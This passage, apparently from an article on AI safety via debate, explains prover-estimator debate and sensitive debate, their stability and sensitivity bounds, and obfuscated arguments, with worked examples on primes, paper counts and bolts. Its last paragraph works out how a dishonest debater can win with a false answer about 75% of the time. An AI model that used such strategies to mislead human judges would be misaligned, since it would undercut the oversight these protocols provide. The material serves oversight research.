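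Brown-Cohen and colleagues generalize this in their work on the judge's time. One debater writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and the other points to one step that is wrong. If there are s steps, the judge reads log₂ s bits to find that step and three more to check it. Combining 1,024 yes-or-no facts two at a time takes 1,023 steps, so the judge reads about 13 bits. If a judge reads only ℓ bits, the verdict can depend on at most 2^ℓ different bits, even when each bit read determines which one to read next. If the answer depends on all n facts, the judge therefore needs to read at least log₂ n bits, and the method comes close to this limit.

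Kovařík agreed that the paper's examples disappear once debaters can challenge each other. He replied that the examples were meant to show general problems in a simple setting, and that he expected similar problems to return in other forms. He thought that under any rules, some truths would probably be too difficult for a debater to explain to a given judge, and so would lose. He couldn't say what such a truth would look like without knowing the rules.

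Halving assumes that the honest debater knows where the flaw is, but this assumption can fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on obfuscated arguments, describe a debate about whether a large number is prime. The number is the product of two primes, but neither debater can find them. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into intervals, and says that no interval contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that proves her wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, so he doesn't know which interval to challenge and loses if he picks the wrong one.

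### Protocols with fixed roles

*Prover–estimator debate*, the protocol in that paper, lets Bob express uncertainty about where the flaw is. The two debaters have different jobs and always act in the same order:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into a few smaller claims.
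3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together. If these imply that his earlier probability was wrong in the direction Alice predicted, she earns a reward.
4. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with it. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice divides the possible factors into ten intervals. Bob can say that exactly one of her ten claims is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a claim that is true. Bob's probability is then off by only 0.1, and she earns little. If she does the same again, his probability is off by about 0.01.

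The drawback of this protection is that Bob can attack a true argument in the same way, by expressing slight doubt about every part of it. The protocol therefore works only for *stable* arguments. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. When ρ is low, small doubts about the parts lead to only a small doubt about the whole. True arguments that are too unstable lose, because the protocol can't distinguish them from false ones.

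If Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds as well as he can, then in equilibrium her answers are correct on more than 1 − 5ε of the questions, or over 95% when ε = 0.01. This requires that, on all but a very small share of questions, she can answer the smaller claims and her arguments are stable. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated the main theorem, and a revision in July 2026 corrected the error. The guarantee applies only to the average over questions, so any particular answer could still be wrong. Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims per round, so Alice has to use only a few at a time.

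*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* simplifies Bob's job. Alice again breaks her claim into smaller ones, but now she states whether each is true. Bob calculates how sensitive her argument is to errors, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues with that claim. After d levels, a person judges the claim that remains.

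For example, Alice says that most of the 99 papers on a topic support a claim, and that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, so a randomly chosen one exposes her with a probability of at least 17/66, or about ¼. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single false report could be enough to change the majority, and Bob would have a chance of only 1/50. The sensitivity is one divided by this worst-case chance:

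| Alice's argument | Sensitivity ρ |
|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 50 |
| All ten bolts are tight | 10 |
| The number of loose bolts among ten is even | 10 |

Bob doesn't have to know which smaller claim is false. Over d levels, he catches a wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever Alice does. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1 in 1,024, so he would have a 99% chance of catching it at least once in about 4,700 debates. Checking all the papers at every level would take 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, judgments. An honest Alice wins every time if she can answer all the smaller claims and has an argument within the limit. Unlike in prover–estimator debate, these guarantees hold for each question. The paper also proves that no protocol can use substantially fewer than ρᵈ human judgments for such an argument unless it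 uses some knowledge of how those judgments are made.

The bolt example supports Kovařík's expectation. Suppose one of 1,024 bolts is loose, Alice says that all are tight, and Bob doesn't know which one is loose. Repeatedly splitting the bolts in half gives ρ = 2 at each of ten levels, so Bob catches her with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, the same as if he checked one bolt at random. In feature debate, both debaters know the whole world, so Bob would report the loose bolt. The new protocols don't assume such complete knowledge, so questions that depend on every fact become difficult to settle again.

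Neither protocol has a range of optimal answers like the one in feature debate. Only Alice gives an answer, the roles are fixed, and there is no coin toss to average over. When the conditions of the sensitive debate hold, the true answer always wins and a false one sometimes loses, so only the true answer is optimal. In prover–estimator debate, Alice may still answer wrongly in equilibrium on up to a fraction 5ε of the questions.

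Without a suitable argument for the truth, however, a false answer can win almost as often as the true one. Suppose the limit on sensitivity is 4, exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, and a person checks the paper that Bob picks. If Alice reports this honestly, she loses immediately. If she answered yes and said that 66 papers support the claim, she would be wrong about 16 of them and would win a single debate 76% of the time. If she answered no and said that 66 papers don't support it, she would be wrong about 17 and would win 74% of the time. With either answer, she would eventually be caught if the debate were repeated.
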